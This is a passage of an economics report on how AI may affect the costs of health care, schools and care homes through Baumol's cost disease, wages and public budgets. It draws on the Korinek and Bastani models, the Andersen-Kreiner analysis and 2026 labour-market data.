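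Hospitals and insurers also use AI against each other over prior authorisation, the approval that many American insurers require before a treatment. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) reports that several workshop participants described "bot wars", in which each side's software keeps responding to the other's. Each round of a request costs an insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and a provider $20 to $30. If AI halved the cost of a round but doubled the number of rounds, the total cost would stay the same. Better requests could also win more approvals, which would weaken a process thought to cut medical and drug spending by up to 5 per cent.

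PHTI found that AI may make these tasks cheaper for a single organisation but has not lowered costs across the system. Changing the process may work better. In a pilot at Cleveland Clinic, software showed doctors during the visit what an insurer required to approve a drug. The organisations involved reported that appeals fell by 88 per cent.

Higher bills for the same care move money to hospitals from taxpayers, employers and workers without using extra nursing time, though the software and the appeals do use real resources. The gain to hospitals may not last. Dai and colleagues expect insurers to respond by cutting their basic fees, which would leave clinics without scribes worse off than before. Small clinics might then have to buy the software just to recover their old income.

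### When the budget is fixed

In *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down*, an interview with Shryock (2026), PHTI's director Caroline Pearson argues that payment rules will matter more than the technology in deciding whether AI lowers costs. Most of the billing evidence comes from American systems that pay for each visit or admission. In a tax-funded service with a fixed budget, extra demand makes the queue longer and cannot raise spending until the government agrees to pay more.

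Suppose the health service in the first example has a fixed budget of £100,000. When the cost of a treatment falls to £90, it can provide 1,111 treatments a year. If demand rises by 3 per cent, to 1,030, the service can treat every new patient and take 81 people off the waiting list. If demand rises by 15 per cent, to 1,150, the list grows by 39 people a year, even though the service is treating 11 per cent more patients. In that case, neither the waiting list nor the budget would show that AI had raised productivity.

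Shorter queues may attract more patients. Someone who has put up with a bad knee for years may ask for a referral once the wait falls from 18 months to three. This could help explain why waiting lists often fall by less than the number of extra treatments, as happened in England in 2024–25.

More detailed coding is probably a smaller problem in such a system. Dai and colleagues note that payments for primary care in the English NHS depend partly on recorded diagnoses, but expect less scope for AI scribes to shift revenue there. If the national budget is fixed, a practice that records more illness can gain only at the expense of others. The government might still send money to the practices with the best software instead of those with the sickest patients.

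### When higher spending is a benefit

Extra spending is worthwhile if it does more good than the same money would do elsewhere. An analyst therefore needs to know what the money bought.

| Why spending rises | What the extra money buys | Is it a benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| People who went without care now get it | Treatment they needed | Usually |
| AI helps to find a treatment for an untreatable illness | Better health or longer life | Usually, unless the price is excessive |
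| People live longer | More years of life, with pensions and care | Yes, but somebody has to fund it |
| Screening finds harmless cancers | Treatment that cannot help | No |
| Notes become more detailed | Higher income for providers | Only if they were underpaid before, or if better records improve care |
| Insurers and hospitals argue more | Software and appeals | No |

In the Brookings scenario where people live longer and nothing else changes, the 2044 deficit is $561 billion larger and there are 5.2 million more Americans aged 65 or over. That is about $108,000 for each additional person that year, in 2044 dollars and including interest on the extra borrowing. Few people would call this outcome a failure of medicine, but the government would still have to pay for it.

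Spending can also rise while the cost disease eases. In the last row of the first table, each treatment costs 10 per cent less and 15 per cent more people get one, so the budget is overspent by 3.5 per cent. A hospital manager who reports only the overspend could lose the funding for a tool that works, so the accounts should show the cost per treatment, the number of patients treated and total spending separately.

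## Working out what AI does to the pay of care workers and teachers

Staff pay is the largest cost in most schools, hospitals and care homes, so any forecast of what AI will save there needs an assumption about wages. For a service whose only cost is labour, the arithmetic is roughly:

growth in relative unit cost = growth in real pay − growth in the service's productivity

AI could push the pay of care workers and teachers up or down. If it makes workers elsewhere more productive, hospitals and schools have to match their higher wages. If it displaces those workers instead, more people look for jobs in care and teaching, pay there grows slowly, and those services become relatively cheaper.

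The table shows how much staff costs per patient or pupil would change over ten years, relative to other prices. In one column, the service's productivity grows by 0.5 per cent a year, and in the other, AI doubles that rate to 1 per cent.

| Real pay growth | Service productivity grows 0.5% a year | Service productivity grows 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year, without AI's effect on wages | 16% higher | 10% higher |
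| 3% a year, because AI raises pay elsewhere | 28% higher | 22% higher |
| None, because AI displaces workers elsewhere | 5% lower | 9% lower |

If AI doubles the service's productivity growth but also adds a percentage point to pay growth, staff cost rises by 22 per cent, compared with 16 per cent if AI does neither. In the bottom row, the cost disease disappears only because a nurse's pay does not rise over the ten years, which leaves her earning about 18 per cent less than if it had grown by 2 per cent a year.

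### Why AI could raise wages or lower them

AI reduces the demand for workers when it takes over their work, which economists call the displacement effect. It also lowers costs, which lets companies sell more and so increases the demand for workers. This is called the productivity effect.

Suppose an insurer employs 100 people to handle claims, and AI starts doing 40 per cent of their work. The insurer now needs only 60 people to handle the same number of claims. If cheaper insurance doubles the number of claims, it needs 120 people, so the productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect. If claims rise by only a quarter, it needs 75. Across a whole economy, the productivity effect also includes jobs in other industries, because people who save money on insurance spend it on something else.

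Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, calculates which effect is larger in a model where companies use labour, ordinary capital such as buildings, and AI capital. For a small increase in AI capital, with hours of work and ordinary capital held fixed:

growth in wages = [(1 − α) − (1 − 1/σ)] × *s* × growth in AI capital

Here α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, which Yango sets at 0.33, and *s* is AI's share of what companies spend on labour and AI together, about 0.21. The elasticity of substitution between people and AI is σ. The term (1 − α) gives the productivity effect and (1 − 1/σ) gives the displacement effect. The two effects are equal when σ is 1/α, or about 3.03. AI raises wages when σ is below that threshold and lowers them when σ is above it.

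The next table applies the formula to a 10 per cent increase in AI capital, with *s* the same in every row. It assumes that care workers' pay follows wages in general and that an hour of care stays the same.

| σ | Output | Wages, and so the cost of an hour of care | Cost of an hour of care relative to national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.4% | +1.4% | No change |
| 2 (Yango's assumption) | +1.4% | +0.35% | −1.0% |
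| 3.03 | +1.4% | No change | −1.4% |
| 5 | +1.4% | −0.3% | −1.6% |

With σ at 2, an hour of care becomes more expensive relative to goods but cheaper relative to national income. Wages rise more slowly than output because much of the gain goes to the owners of capital. The country as a whole can afford care more easily, but a shop worker who pays for her mother's care still has to work the same number of hours to cover it.

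Yango considers a σ above 3 implausible, since most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are between 0.4 and 0.7, and even high ones reach only about 1.3. These estimates are a limited guide to AI because they mostly concern older machines, which did one part of a job, and Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. An AI system that could do an entire office job would be a much closer substitute for a person, so σ could rise as AI improves.

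### Different wages for teachers and care workers

Yango's model has only one kind of worker, but AI could lower the pay of teachers while raising the pay of care workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides American workers into two groups. The first is "cognitive" workers, whom AI affects directly. They include managers, programmers and office staff, but also teachers, doctors and nurses. The second group includes care assistants, cooks, builders and drivers.

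Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. It describes three scenarios for 2030, in which AI does 4, 12 or 30 per cent of the economy's work tasks, but gives no probabilities for them. The pay figures in the table are differences from a future without AI. The last two rows are a rough calculation from those figures, assuming that staff make up 70 per cent of costs, that schools and care homes match the pay of their staff's group, and that their productivity and other costs do not change.

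| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Pay of cognitive workers | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay of all other workers | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unit cost of a school | +0.3% | −0.2% | −8% |
| Unit cost of a care home | +0.8% | +4% | +24% |

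In the extreme scenario, displacement relieves the cost disease in schools, but the disease is severe in care homes. The economy is a third larger than it would have been, so demand for building, cooking and care is higher. AI does none of that work, so people who can do it become scarce. To cancel the effect on its costs, a care home would have to provide the same care with 25 per cent fewer staff hours. Robots are unlikely to make that possible by 2030, and Korinek and colleagues leave advances in robotics out of their model.

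Average pay rises by 9.7 per cent in that scenario. A ministry that applied this figure to every service would expect unit costs to rise by about 7 per cent, an estimate far too high for schools and far too low for care homes.

The saving for schools is less certain than the extra cost for care homes. Korinek and colleagues assume that all cognitive workers earn the same wage, but AI can do more of a programmer's job than a teacher's. Teachers' pay would fall along with programmers' pay only if many programmers were willing and able to teach. Otherwise schools might have to pay more, as care homes do.

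Wages also depend on how quickly companies can add data centres and other capital. The scenarios assume that each 1 per cent rise in the price of renting capital increases the amount available by 3 per cent. If the amount increases by only 1 per cent, average pay in the extreme scenario is 9.2 per cent lower than without AI, because the owners of scarce machines take the gains. If capital is available without limit at an unchanged price, average pay is 30 per cent higher than without AI. In the European model of Bastani and colleagues, wages also rise or fall depending on the supply of capital.

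In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle objects that scenarios like Anthropic's cover what AI can produce but leave out what people will want. She points out that electricity transformed the economy, yet generating it makes up only about 2 per cent of British GDP. She expects economic value to shift towards human relationships as the output of machines becomes almost free. If she is right, demand could support the pay of teachers as well as care workers, and their services would become more expensive. She does not estimate the size of this shift.

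### What the labour market showed by late 2026

By late 2026 there was little sign that AI had changed wages or employment across the American economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, reviewed evidence mostly up to June and described the effects on the labour market so far as "small and somewhat mixed". They found some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Most companies were using AI lightly or not at all, and they expect most of the transition to come later.

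The clearest sign of displacement is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) used payroll records for millions of Americans up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no such gap. Other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain from 2022, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University.

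AI may not explain all of this, since interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies cut back on hiring. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is too early to claim that AI has harmed particular groups of workers. But if AI is even part of the cause, schools and hospitals could notice the effect early, because many of their recruits are new graduates.

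American unemployment fell from 4.5 per cent in November 2025 to 4.0 per cent a year later, even though slightly fewer people were in work. The share of adults working or looking for work dropped from 62.5 to 61.8 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Some of the people who left the labour force had probably retired, so these figures cannot show whether AI displaced workers.

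#### Growth in health and care jobs

In the 12 months before November 2026, American health care added an average of 30,000 jobs a month, about 45 per cent of the country's total increase. Yet it accounted for only about 12 per cent of all jobs, according to Altarum's *August 2026 Labor Brief* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Health care and social assistance employment increased by 2.9 percent* (2026) reports a gain of 680,500 jobs in the year to March 2026, while total employment hardly changed, so the rest of the economy must have lost nearly as many jobs as health and social care gained.

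*AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (Haver Analytics, 2025) finds that health and social care jobs have grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan since the end of 2023. It attributes most of this to ageing populations and pandemic backlogs, so the growth is weak evidence that AI is pushing office workers into care.

Pay and vacancies can help distinguish the two explanations. When more patients need care, employers compete for staff, so pay rises faster than in similar jobs and posts stay empty. When displaced workers are looking for jobs, vacancies fill and pay falls behind. An analyst could compare the 3.0 per cent rise in American pay in the year to November 2026 with the separate rises for nurses, care assistants and teachers.

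Fortune (2026) cites a government projection that the United States will have 8 per cent too few nurses by 2028. In England, the share of social care posts that were vacant fell from about 10.6 per cent in 2021–22 to 7 per cent in 2024–25, mainly because employers recruited many care workers from abroad after the government relaxed its visa rules. Displacement by AI would also reduce vacancies, so a fall is evidence of it only if the new recruits come from jobs that AI has affected.

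### Whether displaced office workers would move into care and teaching

Most American office workers who lose their jobs and find new ones stay in similar work. Korinek and colleagues used official surveys from 2010 to 2019 to follow unemployed people into their next jobs. Among cognitive workers who found one, 19 per cent moved to non-cognitive occupations. The figure was 28 per cent for sales and office staff and 10 per cent for managers and professionals. Far fewer will have gone into care, because non-cognitive occupations also include warehouse, kitchen and construction work.

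These figures do not show how many became teachers or nurses, who count as cognitive workers themselves. In England, a nursing degree normally takes three years and postgraduate teacher training about one, whereas a care assistant can often start within weeks. Displaced workers could therefore affect the pay of care assistants first, although someone used to a manager's salary might look for almost any other job before accepting a care worker's pay.

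The scenarios' results depend heavily on how easily people change jobs. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive workers' searches for jobs in the other group are only about a quarter as effective as in the past. If more of them could become care assistants, care workers' pay would rise less and cognitive workers' pay would fall less. A government that paid for retraining might therefore reduce both unemployment and the cost of care.

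Teaching has attracted more people when other jobs were scarce. The number starting teacher training in England rose by about a fifth in 2020, during the pandemic, and had fallen below its earlier level by 2022. The economists Markus Nagler, Marc Piopiunik and Martin West found that teachers in Florida who had entered the profession during recessions raised pupils' maths scores more than their colleagues did. If AI displaced graduates from other professions, schools might gain better teachers as well as cheaper ones. Many of the English recruits presumably wanted a safe job during a short crisis, so people whose occupation had permanently shrunk might stay in teaching longer.

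### How governments set public pay

Market wages affect public budgets through political decisions, often with a long delay. In Britain, independent pay review bodies consider recruitment, staff turnover, pay in other jobs and what the government can afford. They recommend pay rises for teachers, nurses and several other groups, and ministers decide whether to accept them.

Ministers can hold pay down for years. The British government froze most public employees' pay for two years early in the 2010s, then generally limited rises to 1 per cent until 2017. By 2022, experienced teachers in England earned about 13 per cent less, after inflation, than in 2010. This partly hid the rising relative cost that Baumol predicted, because schools paid less than they needed to in order to keep up with other employers. Instead, schools found it harder to fill posts. In 2023–24 they had about six unfilled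 posts for every 1,000 teachers, roughly six times the rate in 2010–11.

Holding pay down usually postpones the cost. Suppose real pay elsewhere grows by 2 per cent a year while a government raises teachers' pay only in line with prices. After ten years, teachers earn 18 per cent less than if their pay had kept up with pay elsewhere, and closing the gap takes a real rise of 22 per cent. An analyst who looked only at those ten years would conclude that the cost disease had not affected teaching.

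Britain faced a bill of this kind in July 2024, when the new Labour government accepted the pay review bodies' recommendation of 5.5 per cent rises for millions of public employees. Econlib's *Baumol's Cost Disease Comes to Britain* says the awards covered more than 500,000 teachers and about 1.3 million NHS staff. The awards made up about half of the £20 billion budget shortfall the government said it had inherited. Critics complained that the rises were not tied to higher productivity, and the article replies that this is how the cost disease works.

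But one year's award is weak evidence of the cost disease. British consumer prices had risen by about a fifth in the previous three years, and nurses and teachers had gone on strike over the fall in their real pay. Some of the 5.5 per cent made up for that fall. Pay freezes and the large awards that follow them even out only over a decade or more.

English care assistants have had no pay review body. Most work for private companies or charities, which get much of their income from local councils, and many earn little more than the minimum wage. In recent years the government has aimed to keep that minimum at about two-thirds of median hourly pay. If AI raises pay in the middle of the labour market, the minimum rises too, and care homes have to pay more even if they have plenty of applicants. If AI displaces workers, the minimum limits how far care homes can cut pay, so they would have fewer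 vacancies and lower turnover but save little money.

Displacement would also lower a school's costs slowly, because public employers rarely cut salaries. But even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn only slightly less in 2030 than in mid-2026. Most of their 11.5 per cent shortfall is pay growth they would otherwise have had. A government could therefore get most of the school saving in the scenario table by raising teachers' pay only in line with prices for three and a half years. If AI had not weakened the demand for graduates, however, the same policy would drive teachers away.

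Vacancies and turnover show which of these is happening, and they also cost money. Suppose a hospital employs 1,000 nurses at £50,000 each and saves £1.5 million a year by keeping their pay 3 per cent below what other employers offer. If 50 nurses leave and the hospital replaces them with agency staff who cost 50 per cent more, it spends an extra £1.25 million a year, which cancels most of the saving. A manager who budgets for low pay growth should check each year whether posts are still easy to fill.

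## Testing whether economic growth would pay for the services

If AI makes the rest of the economy more productive, public employers may have to pay higher wages, but governments also have more income to tax. The effect on the budget depends on how much more care and schooling people want. It also depends on whether the new income goes to workers or to owners of capital, because most European countries tax wages more heavily than income from capital.

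### Why growth can cover the same services

Baumol feared that the cost disease would eventually push taxes so high that raising them further would bring in less money. Andersen and Kreiner proved that this need not happen. They took Baumol's two sectors and added a government that taxes earnings to provide a public service, in a society where some people earn more than others. Their proof has three steps:

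1. Let productivity grow, hold the quantity of the service constant, and find the outcome that leaves everyone exactly as well off as before. Each person works the same hours and buys the same goods, although wages have risen.
2. Raise each person's tax by the full increase in their earnings. Nobody has a reason to work less, because the higher wage exactly offsets the higher tax and an extra hour of work still buys as much as it did.
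3. Compare the extra revenue with the extra cost.

The comparison in the third step is:

money left over = *g* × total earnings − productivity gap × spending on the service

Here *g* is productivity growth in the progressive sector. The productivity gap can exceed *g* only if the service's productivity falls, and spending on the service is always less than total earnings. So some money is always left over, which the government can use to make people better off.

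Suppose total earnings are 100, and the government collects 20 in tax and spends it all on the service. Productivity grows by 2 per cent in the progressive sector and 0.5 per cent in the service. Earnings rise to 102 and the government takes the whole increase, so it collects 22. The service now costs 20.3, which leaves the government 1.7.

This solution raises the average tax rate at every income level. In the example, the rate rises from 20 to 21.6 per cent. If the government returned the 1.7 to taxpayers, however, the rate would fall to 19.9 per cent. The cost disease therefore doesn't force tax rates up as long as people are content with the same quantity of the service. Bergh (2016) similarly argues in *The Future of Welfare Services* that faster productivity growth elsewhere does not require higher tax rates if the public sector employs a constant share of the workforce.

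People usually want more of a service as they get richer, and in that case tax rates have to rise. In the 50-year example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.67, the service's share of spending rises from 18 to 22 per cent. If taxes paid for the whole service, the average tax rate would have to rise by about four percentage points.

There may also be a limit to how large a share of GDP public spending can reach. In *Does the public sector implode from Baumol's cost disease?* (2016), Andersen found that this share has an upper bound when private companies provide services too. According to Bastani and colleagues' summary of his result, with a constant tax rate, public spending stays a constant share of GDP as manufacturing productivity rises.

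Andersen and Kreiner proved that a solution exists, but did not show that a government could carry it out. The government would have to adjust taxes at each income level to match how much people at that level value the service, and Andersen and Kreiner concede that real tax systems may not be flexible enough. They also assume that everyone has the same preferences. A couple with three children and a childless couple on the same income may value schools very differently, yet they would pay the same tax.

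van der Ploeg (2007), in *Sustainable Social Spending and Stagnant Public Services*, is less optimistic. In his model, taxes and public employment rise as private companies become more productive, provided that people do not regard private goods as a good substitute for public services, taxes have little effect on how much they work, and there are few dependants. Otherwise private wealth grows while public services decay.

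### When public pay and benefits follow private wages

Andersen (2015), in *The Nordic welfare model and welfare services*, describes as a myth the common hope among politicians that faster growth will spare them difficult budget choices. Suppose a government collects 50 from an economy of 100, and spends 25 on public employees' pay and 25 on pensions and other benefits. Productivity growth in private companies then raises wages by 10 per cent. Revenue rises to 55, but public employers have to match the higher wages, so pay costs 27.5. If benefits also keep up with wages, they cost another 27.5, which uses up the remaining revenue and leaves, in Andersen's words, "no bonanza for policy makers".

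If a ministry counted the extra revenue from AI but assumed that pay and benefits would stay at their old level, it would forecast a surplus of 5 that would not occur. It could create that surplus by letting benefits fall behind wages, but this would increase inequality. It could also hold down public pay, but only until posts became too hard to fill.

The Nordic countries expanded their services as they grew richer, but they were also helped by rising taxes and by more women joining the labour force, and they cannot expect that help again. Andersen notes that their taxes rose from about 25 per cent of GDP in 1960 to around 50 per cent. About 40 per cent of Nordic women were outside the labour force in the early 1970s, compared with under 20 per cent by 2012.

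Productivity growth inside public services has a much larger effect on the budget. Andersen uses estimates from the Swedish government's 2013 budget, which assume that people work slightly less each year until 2099 and that service standards rise by 0.2 per cent a year. Standards had previously risen by about 0.7 per cent a year, after allowing for population changes. To afford both changes, Sweden would need a budget surplus of about 5.5 per cent of GDP. Andersen calculates that extra public sector productivity growth of about 0.5 per cent a year would pay for them. He thinks this is achievable, but only with deliberate effort.

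Andersen's argument depends on wages growing as fast as the economy. They might not if AI moves income from workers to the owners of machines. Public-sector pay would then rise more slowly than GDP, but so would revenue from taxes on wages.

### A model with machines

Bastani and colleagues built a model to measure these effects. They start from the primary deficit, which is government spending minus revenue, leaving out interest on debt. As a share of value added (roughly GDP before taxes on products), it is:

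primary deficit = *s*<sub>E</sub> − τ<sub>L</sub> × *s*<sub>L</sub> − τ<sub>K</sub> × (1 − *s*<sub>L</sub>) − τ<sub>c</sub> × (1 − *s*<sub>E</sub>) − other items

| Symbol | Meaning | EU value in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| *s*<sub>E</sub> | Public services' share of value added | 18.3% |
| *s*<sub>L</sub> | Labour share | 51.9% |
| τ<sub>L</sub> | Tax rate on labour income | 37.0% |
| τ<sub>K</sub> | Tax rate on capital income | 19.6% |
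| τ<sub>c</sub> | Tax rate on private consumption | 19.6% |

The "other items" are all remaining taxes minus pensions, benefits and other spending. Bastani and colleagues hold them constant as a share of value added. When €1 of income moves from labour to capital, the government loses 17.4 cents, the difference between the two tax rates.

To produce anything in the model, somebody or something has to do a range of tasks. Machines can do a share *I*<sub>m</sub> of the tasks in the market sector and a share *I*<sub>s</sub> in public services, and people do the rest. AI increases these shares. From the share of costs that goes to pay, Bastani and colleagues put *I*<sub>m</sub> at 54 per cent and *I*<sub>s</sub> at 22 per cent in the EU. The relative cost of public services is then:

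relative cost = (*W* × *A*<sub>K</sub> ÷ *R*)<sup>(*I*<sub>m</sub> − *I*<sub>s</sub>)</sup>

*W* is the wage, *R* is the rent for a unit of capital, and *A*<sub>K</sub> is how much of a task that unit can do. The expression in the first brackets is the cost of a person doing a task divided by the cost of a machine doing it. Bastani and colleagues assume that a machine initially saves 20 per cent, so this ratio starts at 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. The exponent, about 0.32, measures how much more public services depend on people than the market sector does.

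The formula shows why equal automation in both sectors would still raise the relative cost of public services. If AI takes over another 5 per cent of all tasks in each sector, the exponent stays the same but wages rise by 2.8 per cent. The ratio goes from 1.25 to 1.28, and public services become 0.9 per cent more expensive. If public services automate only half as many extra tasks, the exponent rises too, and the cost increases by 1.5 per cent. To keep the relative cost unchanged, public services would have to automate about another 8.4 per cent of all their tasks while the market sector automated another 5 per cent.

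### What growth does to the European Union's budget

In the benchmark scenario, AI raises the share of tasks that are automated by 5 percentage points in the market sector and 2.5 points in public services. Bastani and colleagues chose these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. A rise of one point corresponds to about five to ten years of past decline in the labour share, so the benchmark would take 25 to 50 years at that pace, though AI may bring it about much faster.

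The table shows how the primary deficit changes, as a percentage of value added, if services grow with demand (demand-responsive provision) and if the government freezes their quantity (fixed provision). The output growth figures assume demand-responsive provision.

| Extra tasks automated (market / public) | Output | Deficit, demand-responsive | Deficit, fixed | Growth in services people want | Growth that leaves the deficit unchanged |
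|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0.5 points | +2.2% | +0.17 | −0.31 | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 5 / 0 | +11.0% | +0.83 | −1.29 | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| **5 / 2.5 (benchmark)** | **+12.3%** | **+0.87** | **−1.54** | **11.3%** | **7.3%** |
| 5 / 5 | +13.5% | +0.92 | −1.78 | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| 10 / 10 | +31.2% | +1.85 | −3.55 | 29.8% | 19.9% |

In the benchmark, the economy grows by 12 per cent, but the deficit still rises by nearly 1 per cent of value added if services keep up with demand. This increase is about two-thirds of the rise in age-related public spending that the European Commission projects for the EU between 2022 and 2070. If the government froze the quantity of services, the deficit would fall by about 1.5 per cent. Private consumption would then grow by 17 per cent with no additional school places or hospital treatments, which voters might not accept for long.

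Between these extremes, services could grow by 7.3 per cent without adding to the deficit, while people would want them to grow by 11.3 per cent. Economic growth would therefore pay for about two-thirds of the extra care and teaching they would want.

Under demand-responsive provision, the deficit gets slightly worse as public services automate more, rising from 0.83 to 0.92 per cent in the table's rows with 5 points of market automation. Automation increases output and therefore incomes, so people want still more services, but all of the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital. This isn't a reason for a ministry to avoid automating hospitals, because automation makes their services cheaper, and the growth a government can afford without a larger deficit rises from 6.0 to 8.6 per cent.

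### Why the tax base matters more than the cost disease

The main cause of the 0.87 per cent increase in the benchmark is that income moves from labour to capital. The Baumol effect accounts for less than 0.1 percentage points of the increase. The relative cost of services rises by only 1.5 per cent, and people therefore want slightly less of them than they otherwise would, so their share of value added hardly changes. The next table, calculated from the EU figures, shows an economy that starts with a value added of 100.

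| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour income | 51.9 | 53.3 | 3% |
| Capital income | 48.1 | 59.3 | 23% |
| Value added | 100 | 112.6 | 13% |
| Taxes on labour and capital income | 28.6 | 31.3 | 9% |
| Taxes on consumption | 16.0 | 18.0 | 12% |
| Spending on public services | 18.3 | 20.7 | 13% |
| Left for pensions, benefits and other items | 26.3 | 28.7 | 9% |

The government collects more tax than before, and after paying for the larger services it still has 9 per cent more for everything else. It falls short only because Bastani and colleagues assume that all other spending grows by 13 per cent, in line with the economy. That would require 29.6, and the government has 28.7 left.

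The result depends on this assumption, which is rather generous to pensioners. Wages rise by only 3 per cent in the benchmark, so pensioners would get much larger increases than workers. Cash benefits, including pensions, were 17.6 per cent of the EU's value added in 2023. Their cost would fall by about 2 per cent of value added if they rose only with prices, and by about 1.5 per cent if they rose with wages. Either fall is larger than the 0.87 per cent increase in the deficit, so the budget would improve even if services grew as people want. Bastani and colleagues find the same in all their main EU scenarios.

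An analyst should therefore check how the country adjusts its pensions before using the headline result. The saving could still be smaller than these figures, because pensioners pay tax on their pensions and AI might increase the number of people claiming benefits.

### Other assumptions that change the answer

The next table shows how the benchmark result changes with other assumptions. The last two rows are calculated from the figures for benefits.

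| Assumption | Deficit, demand-responsive | Deficit, fixed provision |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Machines save 30% per task | +0.92 | −1.69 |
| The amount of capital cannot grow | +0.47 | −0.34 |
| Foreigners own all the new capital and pay capital tax at home | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners own all the new capital and pay capital tax where it is used | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Benefits rise with wages | −0.7 | −3.3 |
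| Benefits rise with prices | −1.1 | −3.7 |

If the amount of capital can't grow, wages fall by 9 to 10 per cent, because displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks and machines become more expensive to rent. Public services become cheaper, but output grows by less than 1 per cent, so there is little growth to pay for them. Bastani and colleagues suggest treating this as the short-run result, before companies have built more data centres and robots.

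Foreign ownership is the most worrying variation for Europe, where companies may rent much of their AI from firms abroad. If foreigners own all the capital that automation adds, residents gain only through higher wages. The income that goes abroad escapes the consumption tax, and also the capital tax if each country taxes only its own residents. The deficit then rises by 2.9 per cent of value added, even with services frozen. Part of that increase comes from assuming that benefits grow with domestic output, although residents' incomes would grow far more slowly.

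AI that assists workers has a different effect because it leaves the labour share within each sector unchanged. If it makes public employees more productive, services become cheaper and the deficit falls under both kinds of provision. If it makes private employees more productive, Baumol's cost disease follows. Wages rise throughout the economy, and the deficit grows under demand-responsive provision.

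With the EU figures, a 10 per cent productivity gain for public employees would lower the deficit by roughly 0.4 per cent of value added under demand-responsive provision. The same gain for private employees would raise the deficit by about as much, so equal gains in both sectors would cancel out. AI scribes and lesson-planning tools mostly assist employees in this way, but the time they have saved so far would raise productivity by far less than 10 per cent.

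#### Differences between countries

If services follow demand, the benchmark raises the deficit in every EU country. The increase ranges from 0.41 per cent of value added in Luxembourg to 1.43 per cent in Slovakia, and is 0.42 per cent in the Netherlands, 0.59 in France, 0.86 in Germany and 1.10 in Sweden. If provision is fixed, the deficit falls in every country.

This variation depends mostly on how much more heavily a country taxes labour than capital, and little on the size of its public sector. The difference between the two tax rates is 29 percentage points in Slovakia but only 7 in the Netherlands and Luxembourg. France has one of the largest public service sectors in the EU but a relatively small difference in tax rates, so its deficit grows less than the EU's.

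Some countries' rankings depend on how statisticians classify income. Greece has the second-largest increase in the benchmark, partly because Bastani and colleagues count all the income of self-employed people as capital income. If they count two-thirds of it as labour income instead, Greece falls to 23rd of 27.

#### What the model leaves out

Bastani and colleagues assume that everyone who wants a job has one. They think their results probably understate the strain on public finances, because any unemployment caused by AI would reduce tax revenue and increase spending on benefits. They also leave out interest on public debt, the cost of introducing the technology, and new tasks that AI might create for people. New tasks could keep the labour share from falling and so protect the tax base.

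The model also assumes that demand for services grows in proportion to income, but people have tended to spend a rising share of their income on health care as they got richer. If each 1 per cent of income growth instead raised demand for public services by 1.2 per cent, the deficit in the benchmark would increase by roughly another half a per cent of value added, more than five times as much as the Baumol effect adds.

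The model also treats all profits alike. If a few AI companies earned exceptional profits, the effect on the budget would depend on where those companies paid tax and at what rate. The Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US* raises a similar concern about the tax base, listing the shift from labour to capital income among five forces that could reduce AI's benefit to the federal budget.

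### Changing what governments tax

If benefits keep pace with the economy, a government has to give public services a smaller share of its spending, raise more revenue or charge users. Bergh expects the choice to be political. He thinks politicians may have to raise taxes, let people pay extra for better services, or risk losing public support for the welfare state.

The tax increase needed in the benchmark would be modest. The table shows three ways to close the gap of 0.87 per cent of value added, assuming people and companies do not change their behaviour in response.

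| Tax | Rate now | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| On consumption | 19.6% | about 20.7% |
| On capital income | 19.6% | about 21.3% |
| On labour income | 37.0% | about 38.8% |

In reality, people would change their behaviour in response to taxes, and Andersen warns that the economic damage from a tax grows faster than its rate. A tax on labour discourages work, and its revenue depends on labour's share of income, which AI is shrinking. Taxing capital instead discourages investment in the machines that produce the growth.

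Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, therefore recommend relying more on consumption taxes as AI reduces the role of labour. A constant consumption tax of 25 per cent has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages combined with a one-off 20 per cent tax on existing wealth. A worker who earns €100 and spends it all can buy €80 worth of goods either way. A retired investor living on savings also loses a fifth of their purchasing power, but would lose nothing under a tax on wages alone. The consumption tax doesn't discourage new investment, because it takes the same share whether people spend their money now or later.

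Korinek and Lockwood would also tax economic rents heavily. These are returns above the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, such as monopoly profits or the income from a dataset that nobody else can collect. Taxing rents need not discourage investment, but tax officials can struggle to distinguish them from rewards for taking large risks. During the transition, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the normal return to capital only in a supporting role, where consumption is hard to tax.

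Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, apply this reasoning to the AI taxes that others have proposed:

| Proposal | What it taxes | Their view for now |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services tax | AI services sold to consumers | In favour |
| Token tax | Text or images that AI generates | In favour, if only final users pay |
| Robot services tax | Deliveries and other services by robots | In favour, if only final users pay |
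| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Against |
| Compute tax | Computing power and AI hardware | Against |

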